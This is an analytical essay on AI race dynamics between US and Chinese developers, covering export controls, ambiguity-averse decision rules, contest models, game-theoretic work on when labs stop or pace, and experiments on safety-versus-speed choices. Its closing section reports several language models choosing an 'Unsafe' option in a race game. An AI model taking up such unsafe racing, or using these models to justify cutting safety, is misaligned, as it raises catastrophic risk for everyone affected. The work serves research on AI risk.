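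The restriction did not last, and by January 2026 the Commerce Department had issued a rule allowing sales of the H200, a much faster chip than the H20, to non-military buyers in China. In his letter, Moolenaar asked for strict enforcement of that rule and used DeepSeek as his main example. He argued that DeepSeek had looked like an ordinary company when Nvidia helped it, but that the Chinese military had since started using its models.

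The House committee also wanted the government to "prevent and prepare for strategic surprise" from advanced AI, according to Mintz (2025). It recommended watching China's progress more closely and rewarding people who reported violations of export controls. Better monitoring would reduce the need to guess, so this advice was useful whether or not DeepSeek had hidden chips.

Chinese leaders treated DeepSeek as a success. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended a meeting of technology executives with Xi Jinping on February 17, 2025. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that Huawei's founder told Xi at the meeting that he was less worried about American export controls than before. But he attributed this to chipmaking progress by Huawei and its partners, so his optimism is not evidence that R1 changed Chinese policy.

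### The reaction to Kimi K3

Moonshot's Kimi K3 caused a similar surprise in July 2026. Within days, Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the American lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks" after new models from Moonshot and Alibaba. (Alibaba owns the South China Morning Post, which published the article.) Ryan Fedasiuk, who studies the competition at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Chow, "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on."

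This time officials worried more about copying than about hidden chips, and Bessent threatened sanctions over stolen intellectual property. People in Washington also debated whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models in the United States and how tightly to control access to American models. Anyone could download or test the models in question, but outsiders could not count the chips that the R1 argument had largely been about.

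Governments also measured K3 much sooner. The British and American hacking tests came out three days after its release, while the American institute's evaluation of DeepSeek came eight months after R1. On Raschka's index, K3 was still about three months behind the best closed models at release, only five weeks closer than R1 had been a year and a half earlier.

### Would a hidden stock have been bad news for Washington?

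If DeepSeek had secretly used far more chips to train V3 than it reported, that would have been partly reassuring. Outsiders could test V3, so they knew roughly how good it was. If DeepSeek had used ten times the compute it reported, its methods must have been about ten times less efficient than they seemed.

American officials could respond to smuggled chips by enforcing the law better, but they could do little about efficient methods, which DeepSeek had already published. Zafar reported in *Chinese AI Lab DeepSeek Has 50,000 NVIDIA H100 AI GPUs* that Wang expected export controls to limit Chinese laboratories in future. Nvidia's shareholders would also have been relieved to learn that a model like V3 did need a huge number of chips.

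Chips that DeepSeek had not used to train V3 would have been more worrying, because it could use them for the next model. SemiAnalysis's estimate of 50,000 Hoppers is equivalent to about 24,500 H100e. If DeepSeek had used them all for a single 180-day training run, at the same 35% of full speed, it could have done about 1.3 × 10^26 operations, 40 times as many as for V3. But it also needed chips for experiments and customers, and High-Flyer used some for trading.

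Someone planning for the worst might assume both that V3 had secretly used many more chips than DeepSeek reported and that the company's methods were as efficient as it claimed. These assumptions are inconsistent, because together they imply a much better model than the one people had tested. A planner could still assume that DeepSeek had efficient methods and a large stock of unused chips, which was the dangerous possibility in early 2025.

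The House committee's policy request stayed much the same even as its explanation of DeepSeek's success changed. In April 2025 it attributed that success partly to smuggled chips and asked for stronger export controls. In January 2026 it emphasized efficient training on chips that Nvidia had designed to be legal, and again asked for stricter controls. Maginative's *Anthropic's CEO Defends U.S. Export Controls, Calls DeepSeek's Advances "Expected"* reports that Amodei, who also favored strict controls, saw DeepSeek's mixture of chips as a sign that the controls were working, because it showed how hard the best chips were to get.

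## Deciding by the worst case: ambiguity aversion in contests

In January 2025, nobody outside DeepSeek had a sound basis for saying how likely it was that the company had 50,000 H100s. Decision theorists call this kind of uncertainty ambiguity, as opposed to risk, where people know the probabilities, as with a fair die. Planners can use several cautious rules for choosing under ambiguity, and those who have the same evidence but follow different rules can disagree about whether to race.

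### Ellsberg's urns

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) imagined two urns, each holding 100 balls that are either red or black. The player knows that one urn has 50 of each color but knows nothing about the mix in the other. The player bets on a color, draws a ball, and wins $100 if it is that color. Most people Ellsberg asked did not mind which color they bet on, but they preferred to draw from the urn with the known mix whichever color it was.

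No set of probabilities fits those choices. Someone who prefers the known urn when betting on red seems to think that red has less than a 50% chance in the unknown urn. If they also prefer the known urn when betting on black, they seem to think the same about black. But the two chances must add up to 100%. Many people kept to their choices after Ellsberg explained the inconsistency, including Leonard Savage, the statistician whose theory those choices violated. The effect may be weaker than Ellsberg believed. In *How Much Ambiguity Aversion*, Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve found it only as a secondary phenomenon.

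Ellsberg expected high ambiguity where information was scarce, unreliable or conflicting. His examples included the results of research and development and the tactics of an unfamiliar opponent, and a rival's secret AI program involves both. He suggested that cautious people score each action like this:

score = ρ × expected payoff on the best estimate + (1 − ρ) × lowest expected payoff that seems reasonable

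Here ρ is the person's confidence in the best estimate, from 0 to 1. Suppose the person thinks the unknown urn has between 30 and 70 red balls, most likely 50. A $100 bet on red from that urn scores 35 if ρ is 0.25 and 45 if ρ is 0.75, while the same bet on the known urn scores 50. As evidence accumulates, ρ rises and the two urns become almost equally attractive.

Ellsberg stressed that ambiguity-averse people act as if the worst were somewhat likelier than their best estimate implies, without expecting it to happen. A pure worst-case planner gives the best estimate no weight (ρ = 0), which Ellsberg thought would ignore the evidence behind that estimate.

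### Maxmin and two other rules

The maxmin rule picks the action whose worst expected outcome is best, judged over every belief that seems possible. In symbols, the value of an action f is

value of f = min over P in C of E_P[u(f)]

C is the set of beliefs the planner considers possible, and each belief P in C assigns a probability to every event. The function u measures how good an outcome is, and E_P is the expected value of u if P is correct.

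Suppose again that a precaution costs 10 and would prevent a loss of 100, this time from a rival's strong hidden model. A maxmin planner who puts the chance of such a model between 1% and 20% will take the precaution, because the expected loss could be as high as 20. If new tests narrow the range to between 1% and 5%, the same planner will not, because the expected loss is then at most 5. Maxmin planners can therefore respond to evidence, as long as it narrows their range. Someone who reacts to the mere possibility of a hidden model is in effect using a range that extends to 100%.

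In *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (working paper 1986, journal version 1989), the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that people follow this rule exactly when their choices meet five conditions. Three are standard, such as ranking all actions consistently. The fourth is that mixing two options with the same sure thing never reverses a person's preference between them. The fifth, uncertainty aversion, is that a mixture of two equally good options is at least as good as either alone. For example, a player betting on Ellsberg's unknown urn can toss a coin to choose a color, which gives exactly a 50% chance of winning whatever the urn contains.

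The theorem shows that maxmin is a consistent way to choose, but it does not specify which beliefs planners should include. A planner who includes absurd beliefs will make absurd decisions even when following the rule perfectly.

A less gloomy version of the rule gives some weight to the best case:

value of f = α × lowest expected outcome + (1 − α) × highest expected outcome

Leonid Hurwicz proposed this kind of weighting in 1951. In *Differentiating ambiguity and ambiguity attitude*, Ghirardato and Marinacci (2004) worked out the conditions under which people's choices follow it. An α of 1 gives the maxmin rule, and smaller values describe more hopeful people.

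Savage suggested a different cautious rule, minimax regret. Regret is the difference between what a planner got and what they could have got by knowing the truth. A planner who follows this rule chooses the action whose largest possible regret is smallest, and so considers missed opportunities as well as disasters.

### The Tullock contest

To see what these rules imply for racing, economists can use a model named after Gordon Tullock. Two players spend effort to win a prize, and neither gets the effort back. *Computing Bayes Nash Equilibrium Strategies in Auction Games* (2022) lists research competition and warfare among the uses of such models. In the simplest version, a player who spends x against a rival who spends y wins with probability x/(x + y). This formula is the contest success function. If the prize is worth V, the player's expected payoff is

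V × x/(x + y) − x

The player should keep adding effort until one more unit raises the expected prize by exactly one unit. Setting the derivative of the expected prize equal to 1 gives

Vy/(x + y)² = 1, so x = √(Vy) − y

If y is larger than V, the best response is to spend nothing. The table shows the best responses for a prize of 100.

| Rival's effort | Best response | Chance of winning | Expected payoff |
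|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 80% | 64 |
| 25 | 25 | 50% | 25 |
| 64 | 16 | 20% | 4 |
| 100 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

A player's best response is to spend the most, a quarter of the prize, when the two players are evenly matched. A player facing a weak rival is already likely to win, and extra effort against a very strong rival is mostly wasted. If both players value the prize at 100 and both know this, each spends 25 in equilibrium.

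Effort can take forms other than money. *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (2024) uses a more general formula in which an effort of x counts as a × x^r, where a is the player's efficiency. A secret method that doubled what a rival got from each chip would double the rival's a, which in the simple contest has the same effect as doubling its y. The exponent r affects the contest's decisiveness, or how much a small lead raises the chance of winning.

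### When fear raises effort

A stronger rival lowers the player's payoff whatever effort the player chooses. The worst belief is therefore always that the rival will put in as much effort as it possibly could, and a maxmin player responds to that belief.

Suppose the rival really spends 4 but the player fears it spends 25. The player then spends 25 instead of 16, which raises the chance of winning from 80% to 86% but lowers the expected payoff from 64 to 61. If the rival really spends 25 and the player fears it spends 64, the player spends 16 instead of 25, which lowers the chance of winning from 50% to 39% and the expected payoff from 25 to 23. Both mistakes reduce the expected payoff only slightly. But a player who fears the rival spends 100 drops out, and so gives up an expected payoff of 64 if the rival really spends 4.

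The best response can also be written as √y × (√V − √y), so it is the same for any two rival efforts whose square roots add up to √V. Overestimating the rival therefore raises effort only if

√(actual effort) + √(feared effort) < √V

Suppose the prize is 100 and the rival's actual effort is 4. A player who fears an effort between 4 and 64 spends more than it would if it knew the actual effort, and a player who fears more than 64 spends less. If the rival actually spends 25 or more, any overestimate lowers the player's effort.

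An American planner who assumes that China has a hidden model as good as the best American one fears an even contest, and rivals put in the most effort when they are evenly matched. A planner who assumed that China had an insurmountable lead would have no reason to race, much as McNamara saw no point in a large missile defense.

The larger the prize, the further ahead a rival must be before the player gives up. If the prize is worth 400 instead of 100, the player's best response to a feared effort of 100 is also 100, which is the most effort the player would make against any rival. Someone who thinks the winner of an AI race will dominate the world will therefore keep racing against a rival that would make people who see a smaller prize quit.

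A loss from the rival's victory has the same effect. If the player loses L when the rival wins, the payoff becomes

V × x/(x + y) − L × y/(x + y) − x = (V + L) × x/(x + y) − L − x

The player then spends as if the prize were V + L. Pessimism about the stakes can therefore also raise or lower spending. A maxmin player who is unsure about V assumes a small prize and spends less, but one unsure about L assumes a large loss and spends more.

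Contests can also be more decisive than Tullock's. In an all-pay auction, the player with the highest effort is certain to win. A maxmin player who fears a rival effort of 64 would exert just over 64 to secure the prize of 100, instead of the 16 they would exert in the Tullock contest. They would quit only if they feared an effort of 100 or more. So if a small lead in AI brings a decisive victory, fear of a strong rival increases racing over a much wider range of feared efforts.

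The choice of rule matters as much as the size of the feared threat. The next table shows how much a player who knows only the range of the rival's effort would spend in the simple Tullock contest, again for a prize of 100.

| Range of rival's effort | Maxmin | Equal weight on best and worst | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–25 | 25 | 19 | 20 |
| 25–64 | 16 | 22 | 21 |
| 4–100 | 0 | 14 | 16 |

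When the range is 4 to 100, the maxmin player spends nothing. The player who minimizes regret spends about 16 and ends up at most about 2.2 below the best payoff available, whatever the rival does. Minimax regret seems more sensible here, since the maxmin player forgoes a possible gain of 64 to avoid a loss of about 2.

Players who use ordinary probabilities also behave differently from maxmin players. *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* (2026) analyzes a contest other than a Tullock lottery, in which each player knows how likely every type of rival is. Expected effort in this contest depends only on the mean and variance of the types. A very small chance of a somewhat stronger rival barely changes either number, but a maxmin player who cannot rule that rival out may base their effort on that rival alone.

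### What the models prove

In the examples so far, the rival's effort is fixed. Kelsey and Melkonyan (2018), in *Contests with Ambiguity*, let every player respond to the others. Each player has a belief about what the others will do, which is correct in equilibrium, but does not fully trust it. The player therefore also considers the lowest and highest efforts the others could choose:

perceived chance of winning = (1 − δ) × chance if the belief is right + δα × chance in the worst case + δ(1 − α) × chance in the best case

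The degree of ambiguity, δ, runs from 0 to 1, and α again measures pessimism. Players care only about their average winnings, not about risk.

When two players value the prize equally, ambiguity always lowers their effort, whether they are pessimists or optimists. Without ambiguity, they are evenly matched and each exerts effort worth a quarter of the prize. A pessimist gives extra weight to being far behind and an optimist to being far ahead, so more effort seems less worthwhile to either.

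For example, with a prize of 100, a possible range of 4 to 64 and a δ of 0.5, complete pessimists would each spend about 22 and complete optimists about 19.5, instead of 25. But pessimists would spend less than optimists if the upper end of the range were high enough.

If only one of two otherwise identical players becomes less sure about the other, both cut their effort. The unsure player cuts more and so becomes less likely to win. This gives a player some reason to keep its rival unsure, even if the rival assumes the worst.

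The two-player result depends on the players being equal. Suppose winning is worth 100 to one and 25 to the other, so that without ambiguity they spend 16 and 4. Kelsey and Melkonyan state that ambiguity makes the stronger player spend less in such cases too, but this cannot hold for every range of fears. If the stronger player considers only the worst case, and believes that the rival could spend as much as 36, it spends 24 instead of 16. The weaker player's best response is to cut its own spending from 4 to about 0.5. In this contest, fear makes the stronger player race harder but discourages the weaker one.

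With three or more players, optimism can raise effort above its level without ambiguity. Each of five equal players has only a 20% chance of winning, because it competes against the combined effort of the other four. If it hopes they will do little, the contest looks closer and more effort seems worthwhile. In one of Kelsey and Melkonyan's examples, five players compete for a prize of 10 and would each spend 1.6 without ambiguity. As ambiguity grows, fairly optimistic players (α = 0.3) spend more, up to about 1.9, while very pessimistic players (α = 0.9) spend less.

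There are more than two serious AI developers, so a lab might race because it hopes its rivals are weak. A large research budget is therefore poor evidence that a lab fears its rivals.

Nobody built these models for AI. Kelsey and Melkonyan mention patent races as a case where ambiguity is likely, but their players choose effort only once and cannot build up a lead over several years. *Ambiguity aversion in the all‐pay auction and war of attrition* also lists research contests as a possible application. In *Robust prizes in all-pay contests with loss aversion* (2026), the manager of a contest faces the ambiguity, not knowing how costly effort is for the contestants, and sets prizes to guarantee as much effort as possible in the worst case. The manager's position is similar to that of a government funding several AI laboratories, not that of a laboratory facing a hidden rival.

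### What happens in experiments

People in contest experiments usually spend more than the standard equilibrium predicts, and they differ widely from one another. Kelsey and Melkonyan argue that a mixture of optimists and pessimists could explain both facts. But in their model, ambiguity cannot explain overspending by two equal players. Other researchers have attributed overspending to mistakes, spite or the pleasure of winning.

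A 2015 experiment by Godoy and colleagues fits the two-player result better. Pairs of players spent more when they moved in turn and could see each other's effort than when they chose at the same time. Players who cannot see each other's effort should face more ambiguity, so the model predicts that they will spend less. But taking turns changes the strategy as well as the information, and the researchers did not measure how ambiguous the situation seemed to the players.

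Deck, Hathaway and colleagues tested ambiguity more directly in *Contests with Ambiguous Prizes*, but they made the value of the prize ambiguous, not the rival's strength. They measured each participant's attitude to risk and ambiguity, then compared contests for certain, risky and ambiguous prizes. People invested significantly less when the prize was ambiguous than when they knew the odds. This is consistent with maxmin players, who would assume the prize is small. It is only weak evidence about AI races, where people are also unsure how much they would lose if a rival won.

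### More than one worst case

The main objection to planning for the worst is that there is more than one worst case. A laboratory that speeds up may cause an accident, which the standard Tullock contest model leaves out, and the probability of an accident is also ambiguous.

Suppose a laboratory can either keep its pace or speed up. If it keeps its pace and a rival has a strong hidden model, it loses 100. Speeding up removes that danger but may cause an accident, in which case the laboratory loses 1,000. Its best estimate of the probability that a rival has such a model is 10%, within a range of 5% to 40%, and its best estimate of the probability of an accident is 1%, within a range of 0.5% to 6%. The table shows the expected losses under these invented numbers.

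| What the planner assumes | Loss from keeping pace | Loss from speeding up | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimates for both | 10 | 10 | Either |
| Worst case for the rival only | 40 | 10 | Speed up |
| Worst case for accidents only | 10 | 60 | Keep pace |
| Worst case for both | 40 | 60 | Keep pace |

A planner might apply maxmin to the rival's strength but use a best estimate for the chance of an accident, or do the reverse. Either way, the planner has chosen to downplay one of the two dangers.

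The maxmin rule does not require this choice. Gilboa and Schmeidler showed how to combine separate sets of beliefs about two independent matters, essentially by pairing every belief in one set with every belief in the other. In the example, this pairing gives the last row of the table. A planner who uses a range for the rival and a single figure for accidents is in effect claiming to know the accident risk exactly.

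A laboratory that takes both dangers seriously may still choose to speed up. If it could show that the chance of an accident was at most 3%, the worst expected loss from speeding up would be 30, less than the 40 from keeping its pace. Safety research that lowered this upper limit could therefore make a maxmin planner more willing to race.

Each action also has its own worst case. Keeping pace looks worst if the hidden model is likely, and speeding up looks worst if accidents are likely. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* distinguishes choices that are better under every belief from choices that are better only when people compare the worst cases. Here speeding up is better only if the chance of a hidden model is more than ten times the chance of an accident. Only some of the laboratory's beliefs meet that condition, so its managers may decide to speed up, but they cannot claim that the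 evidence requires it.

Defenders of one-sided caution can reply that some dangers are better understood than others. A planner has good reason to use a best estimate where evidence is strong and the worst case where it is weak. Ellsberg's formula allows for this because ρ can differ between the two dangers. If the laboratory has a ρ of 0.75 for accidents and 0.25 for the rival, the losses are 32.5 for keeping its current pace and 22.5 for speeding up, so it speeds up. Swapping the two values of ρ changes the losses to 17.5 and 47.5, so the laboratory keeps its current pace.

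This is a good reply, but it supports racing only if people understand accidents better than rivals. Chip counts and tests of released models put rough limits on how far ahead a hidden Chinese project could be. We have no similar record for estimating the chance that a much more capable model would cause a catastrophe. In the reply's favor, a laboratory can test its own models but not a rival's secret ones, although its tests can miss things.

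People may also misjudge which dangers they understand. Fox and Tversky (1995), in *Ambiguity aversion and comparative ignorance*, found that people avoided vague bets when comparing them with clear ones, but that the aversion seemed to disappear when they judged a vague bet alone. A hidden foreign program may therefore seem especially alarming when compared with a familiar project at home. Ellsberg warned that confidence in familiar activities can be "self-deceptive", because people overlook some ways those activities could go wrong. Managers who see their own laboratory's models every day, but never a rival's secret ones, may feel surer about the risk of accidents than their evidence allows.

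## What race models predict when capabilities are hidden

The Tullock contest leaves out accidents, so it cannot show how fear of a rival affects safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, includes accidents. In its model, AI developers can go faster by giving up safety, and the one with the best performance always wins. The model predicts that when losing is nearly as bad as a disaster, the race is more dangerous if developers know each other's capabilities than if they know only their own.

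Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) added luck to this model in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* and found that the result often reverses.

### Trading safety for speed

In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, two states race to build a powerful and dangerous technology. Each starts with a random capability x between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a state down:

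performance = x − s

The winner then uses the technology. It works with probability s, and otherwise a disaster harms both states equally. A state gets 1 if it wins and the technology works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − η if its rival wins and the technology works, where η is enmity. When η is 0.9, a rival's safe victory is worth only 0.1, little better than a disaster.

The contest success function turns performance into a chance of winning:

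chance that state 1 wins = e^(m × performance of 1) / (e^(m × performance of 1) + e^(m × performance of 2))

Here m is decisiveness, or how much a performance lead raises the chance of winning. If m is 0, each side has a 50% chance whatever the lead. A lead of 0.1 gives a 62% chance of winning if m is 5 and a 99% chance if m is 50.

Decisiveness can change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the range had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast when it would have a bomb, and it greatly increased its spending. Emery-Xu and colleagues interpret this as a rise in decisiveness, because extra effort had become much more likely to bring success.

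### What a leader loses by underrating its lead

The arithmetic is simplest when both states know both capabilities and the better performer is certain to win. Suppose the leader's capability exceeds the laggard's by Δ. If the laggard loses, it gets (1 − η) × the leader's safety. It therefore gains by winning only if it can do so with a safety level above that amount. To keep the laggard from overtaking, the leader needs

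x − s ≥ (x − Δ) − (1 − η) × s, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/η

The leader chooses the highest safety level that meets this condition, so its safety level is min(1, Δ/η). With an enmity of 0.9, the leader's safety level is 0.5 if its lead is 0.45, and only 0.1 if its lead is 0.09.

Suppose a state has a lead of 0.45 but thinks its lead is only 0.09, perhaps because it assumes that its rival has a strong unreleased AI system. This case goes beyond the race model, in which both states know the true lead. The mistaken leader would choose a safety level of 0.1 instead of 0.5, which raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 90%. It would have won the race at the higher safety level too, so it gains nothing by giving up safety. If it assumed the worst and thought it had no lead, it would choose no safety and disaster would be certain.

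Overestimating a lead is dangerous too. A leader that is 0.09 ahead but thinks it is 0.45 ahead would choose a safety level of 0.5 and fall behind in performance. It would then lose to its rival, which would choose a safety level of 0.01 if it knew the true gap.

### When public capabilities make a race more dangerous

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare three situations. Capabilities may be public, each state may know only its own, or neither may know even that.

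A state that knows only its own capability has to choose its safety level based on that alone. If the better performer always wins, that level in the model is x/(1 + η), capped at 1. Weak states therefore cut safety heavily, even when their rival is too strong to catch or is weaker than they are. When capabilities are public, safety depends instead on the gap between the states. The table compares two pairs of states with an enmity of 0.9.

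| Capabilities | Leader's safety if each state knows only its own | Leader's safety if both capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|
| 1.30 and 1.21 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 and 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.50 |

Making capabilities public is disastrous for the two strong states, which discover that they are almost level, but it helps the two weak ones because the leader learns that it can be careful without losing the race.

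Which effect is larger depends on decisiveness, m. Emery-Xu and colleagues plotted the overall chance of disaster for an enmity of 0.9 and capabilities between 0 and 1.44. Disaster was less likely with public capabilities than with private ones when m was below about 6, and more likely when m was above it. As m falls, luck matters more and a small cut in safety no longer wins a close race. Two evenly matched states that know they are level therefore quickly become more careful, while states that know only their own capability respond more slowly.

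The threshold of 6 depends on the numbers used here. With these numbers, the two risks are equal again, at about 49%, in the extreme case where the better performer is certain to win. If capabilities varied more widely, public information would still be riskier in that case.

States that don't know their own capability are always at least as safe as states that know only their own. In the same extreme case, both choose a safety level of 0.8, so the chance of disaster is 20%. Neither state knows that it is weak, so neither has that reason to take more risk. But a real government or laboratory usually has some idea of what it can do.

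Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with historical cases. In the missile gap, a state that thought it was behind raced to catch up. The public launch of Sputnik set off a space race between two countries that were only four months apart. South Africa, by contrast, built nuclear weapons in secret without prompting its rivals to race. These cases fit the model but don't test it, because they were chosen to explain it. The missile gap fits only loosely, since the Americans were wrong about Soviet forces, while states in the model know how likely each level of capability is.

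The risk is higher if the loser can also cause a disaster, for example by running dangerous tests before the race ends. Each state then benefits less from its own caution, so it is less cautious. If the winner's and loser's safety levels affect the risk equally, states that know neither their own capability nor their rival's cut their safety from 0.8 to 0.44 in the extreme case, and the chance of disaster rises from 20% to 56%.

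### When firms are slow to see a rival stop

AI companies can react to each other, unlike the states in that model, which choose their level of safety only once. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

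Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, ask what prevents two such firms from stopping. Each firm advances its technology at the same steady speed until it stops for good. Its profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. As long as either firm is advancing, a disaster could end both firms' profits. Once both have stopped, the risk is gone and they keep earning from what they have built.

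If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race always ends. Beyond a certain point, a firm would rather stop than continue alone. A firm that stops at that point knows its rival will see this and stop too, so neither goes further.

Suppose a firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay. During the delay, the firm that stopped loses profits to a rival that is still improving, and the danger continues. If the delay is long enough, a firm that expects its rival to keep racing does best to race as well. Both can then race until disaster, which is certain to come eventually. Stopping together is still an equilibrium, so slow detection makes such a race possible but not inevitable.

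One of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples gives a sense of scale, if its unit of time is a year. Firms discount future profits at 10% a year. Each firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 50% a year, and its rival's progress lowers them at 25%. Racing is extremely dangerous, with a 63% chance of disaster within a year. In multiples of current annual profit, the outcomes are worth:

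- 10 to each firm if both stop now
- 1.18 to each firm if both race forever
- 0.74 to a firm that stops while its rival never does

In this example, endless racing is an equilibrium only if the average delay is more than 15 years. Even if the danger were barely high enough for the firms to want a joint stop, the delay would have to exceed five years. Firms that are sure their rivals are sensible would therefore race forever only if their information were very poor.

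### Doubts about whether a rival would ever stop

Distrust does more damage than slow detection in the model. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each firm may be "crazy", meaning that it will never stop, whatever its rival does. Each firm knows whether it is crazy itself but can only assign a probability to its rival being crazy. A common worst-case assumption about China, or about America, is similar: that the other side will race regardless.

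The outcome depends on how likely each firm thinks it is that the other is rational. In the example, with an average detection delay of two years:

- Below about 9%, every equilibrium is a race to disaster.
- Between 9% and 17%, rational firms may stop together immediately or race forever, depending on what each expects of the other.
- Above 17%, stopping first becomes worthwhile, because a rational rival will follow once it notices. Two rational firms may still race forever, but the chance of this falls quickly as trust rises. If each thinks the other is as likely to be rational as not, it is at most 4%.

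These thresholds are low because a joint stop is worth much more than a race. A firm that sees a 20% chance that its rival is rational would gain by stopping first. A worst-case planner assumes the rival will never stop, so it would race however good the monitoring was. The thresholds would be higher if disaster were less likely or less harmful to the firms.

Faster detection can at first make stopping harder. Suppose each firm thinks the other has only about an 8% chance of being rational (odds of 0.09 to 1). The table shows what three plans are worth to a firm, calculated from the formulas in *Racing to Ruin*. Racing forever is worth 1.18 to a firm if its rival does too.

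| Average detection delay | Stop now, expecting a rational rival to stop too | Race until it is clear that the rival has stopped | Stop first while the rival is still racing | Possible outcomes for two rational firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1.51 | 1.46 | 0.89 | Stopping together or racing forever |
| 1 year | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | Racing forever |
| 6 months | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | One stops and the other follows, or they may race forever |

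If confirming that a rival has stopped takes three years, a firm that expects a rational rival to stop now will stop too, because waiting for confirmation would mean years of extra danger. With a one-year delay, waiting adds less danger and becomes the better plan, but both firms reason this way, so neither stops. Once the delay is down to about six months, a firm can accept the risk of stopping first, because a rational rival will soon notice and follow. In the example, the harmful range is an average delay of between about seven and about 28 months.

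When trust is this low, fast detection alone gives only a weak guarantee against an endless race. The probability that two rational firms race forever could still be up to 90% if detection took six months, and up to 30% even if it were instant. If each firm thought the other had a 50% chance of being rational, the maximum probability with six-month detection would be below 1%.

The results also depend on firms being unable to restart once they stop. Fudenberg and Koh note that if firms could restart, the threat of doing so might prolong a race or support an earlier stop. They also consider technology that stays dangerous after both firms have stopped. In that case, firms that already face a severe risk have less future profit to protect, so they are more willing to race.

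### Models hidden until deployment

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) studies firms that slow down instead of stopping. Each firm can choose any speed from zero to a maximum and change it at any time. Safety research advances steadily at a fraction g of the maximum speed. Disaster is possible only while the more advanced firm's capability is ahead of safety. Firms can therefore avoid all risk by pacing, or advancing exactly as fast as safety does.

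Whether they will do so depends on how dangerous racing is. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. Fudenberg and Koh express the danger of racing as a constant yearly hazard that would make it equally costly, and compare it with two thresholds:

lower threshold = (1 − g) × (α − β)

upper threshold = (1 − g) × α

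Below the lower threshold, firms cannot keep pacing, because each would rather race even if its rival then raced too. Above the upper threshold, pacing is an equilibrium and unconditional racing is not. Between the two, both are equilibria, and each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Faster safety progress lowers both thresholds, which makes pacing easier to sustain.

These results assume that firms can see each other's capabilities. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a new model stays hidden for a fixed time before its developer deploys it, so a firm that secretly speeds up can build a lead before its rival responds. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for about 15 weeks before the company released a comparable model. With a 15-week lag and safety advancing at half the maximum speed, the firm that secretly sped up would gain the equivalent of seven and a half weeks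 of progress at maximum speed.

When the danger lies between the thresholds, firms can sustain pacing by threatening to race if they discover cheating, but only if the lag is short enough. Suppose that α is 0.5 a year, β is 0.25, g is one half and firms discount the future at 30% a year. The thresholds are then 0.125 and 0.25. If the hazard is the same however far capability is ahead of safety, the formula gives these limits:

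| Hazard while ahead of safety (per year) | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| 0.13 | 3 months |
| 0.15 | 14 months |
| 0.20 | 4.5 years |

With these invented numbers, a few months of secrecy would end the pacing arrangement only if the danger were barely high enough to sustain it. If the danger is above the upper threshold, pacing can continue however long it takes to detect a rival's racing, because a firm that races ahead of safety hurts itself even if its rival never finds out.

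Fudenberg and Koh suggest firms could shorten the lag by letting outside evaluators such as METR follow their internal work. That would help only if rivals believed the evaluators. In equilibrium, each firm correctly believes the other is pacing during the hidden period. A firm that assumed its rival was secretly racing would have no reason to hold back when the danger is between the thresholds, and its rival would eventually see it racing.

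### How people play an AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a race for money online. Each participant ran a company competing against one other. In every round, each chose either Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The company with the most steps won a prize worth £2.

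Unsafe choices carried a risk only for the winner. A winner who had always chosen Unsafe had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing everything earned in the race, depending on the group. A winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time faced half that risk.

The main analysis covered 338 people in 172 pairs and 2,888 decisions from the second round onward. Participants chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, 55.8% when it was 60% and 56.4% when it was 90%. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would be safer at 90% than at 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The 60% and 90% groups differed by only 0.03 standard deviations, while the 10% group, which the researchers added later, differed from each by about a third of a standard deviation.

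The researchers also looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that participants responded to their opponent's last choice. If the opponent had just chosen Unsafe, the odds that a participant would do the same were about 2.4 times higher, which would raise a 50% chance to about 70%. This link may not be entirely causal, because both players' choices depended on what had happened earlier in the race.

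The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. In one version of the analysis, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by 26%, but only after a round in which both players had chosen Safe, and the result was barely statistically significant. When the player had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction. In a simpler version, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe.

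The experiment also provides little evidence about hidden capabilities, because both players could always see each other's progress, choices and accumulated risk. Its setbacks hurt only the winner, whereas the disasters in the race models hurt everyone.

### How language models play the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) had seven AI models play the two-player game. They compared 420 sequences of play from the models, 60 from each, with 340 from humans. The table shows how often each chose Unsafe in the first five rounds.

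| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73–83% |

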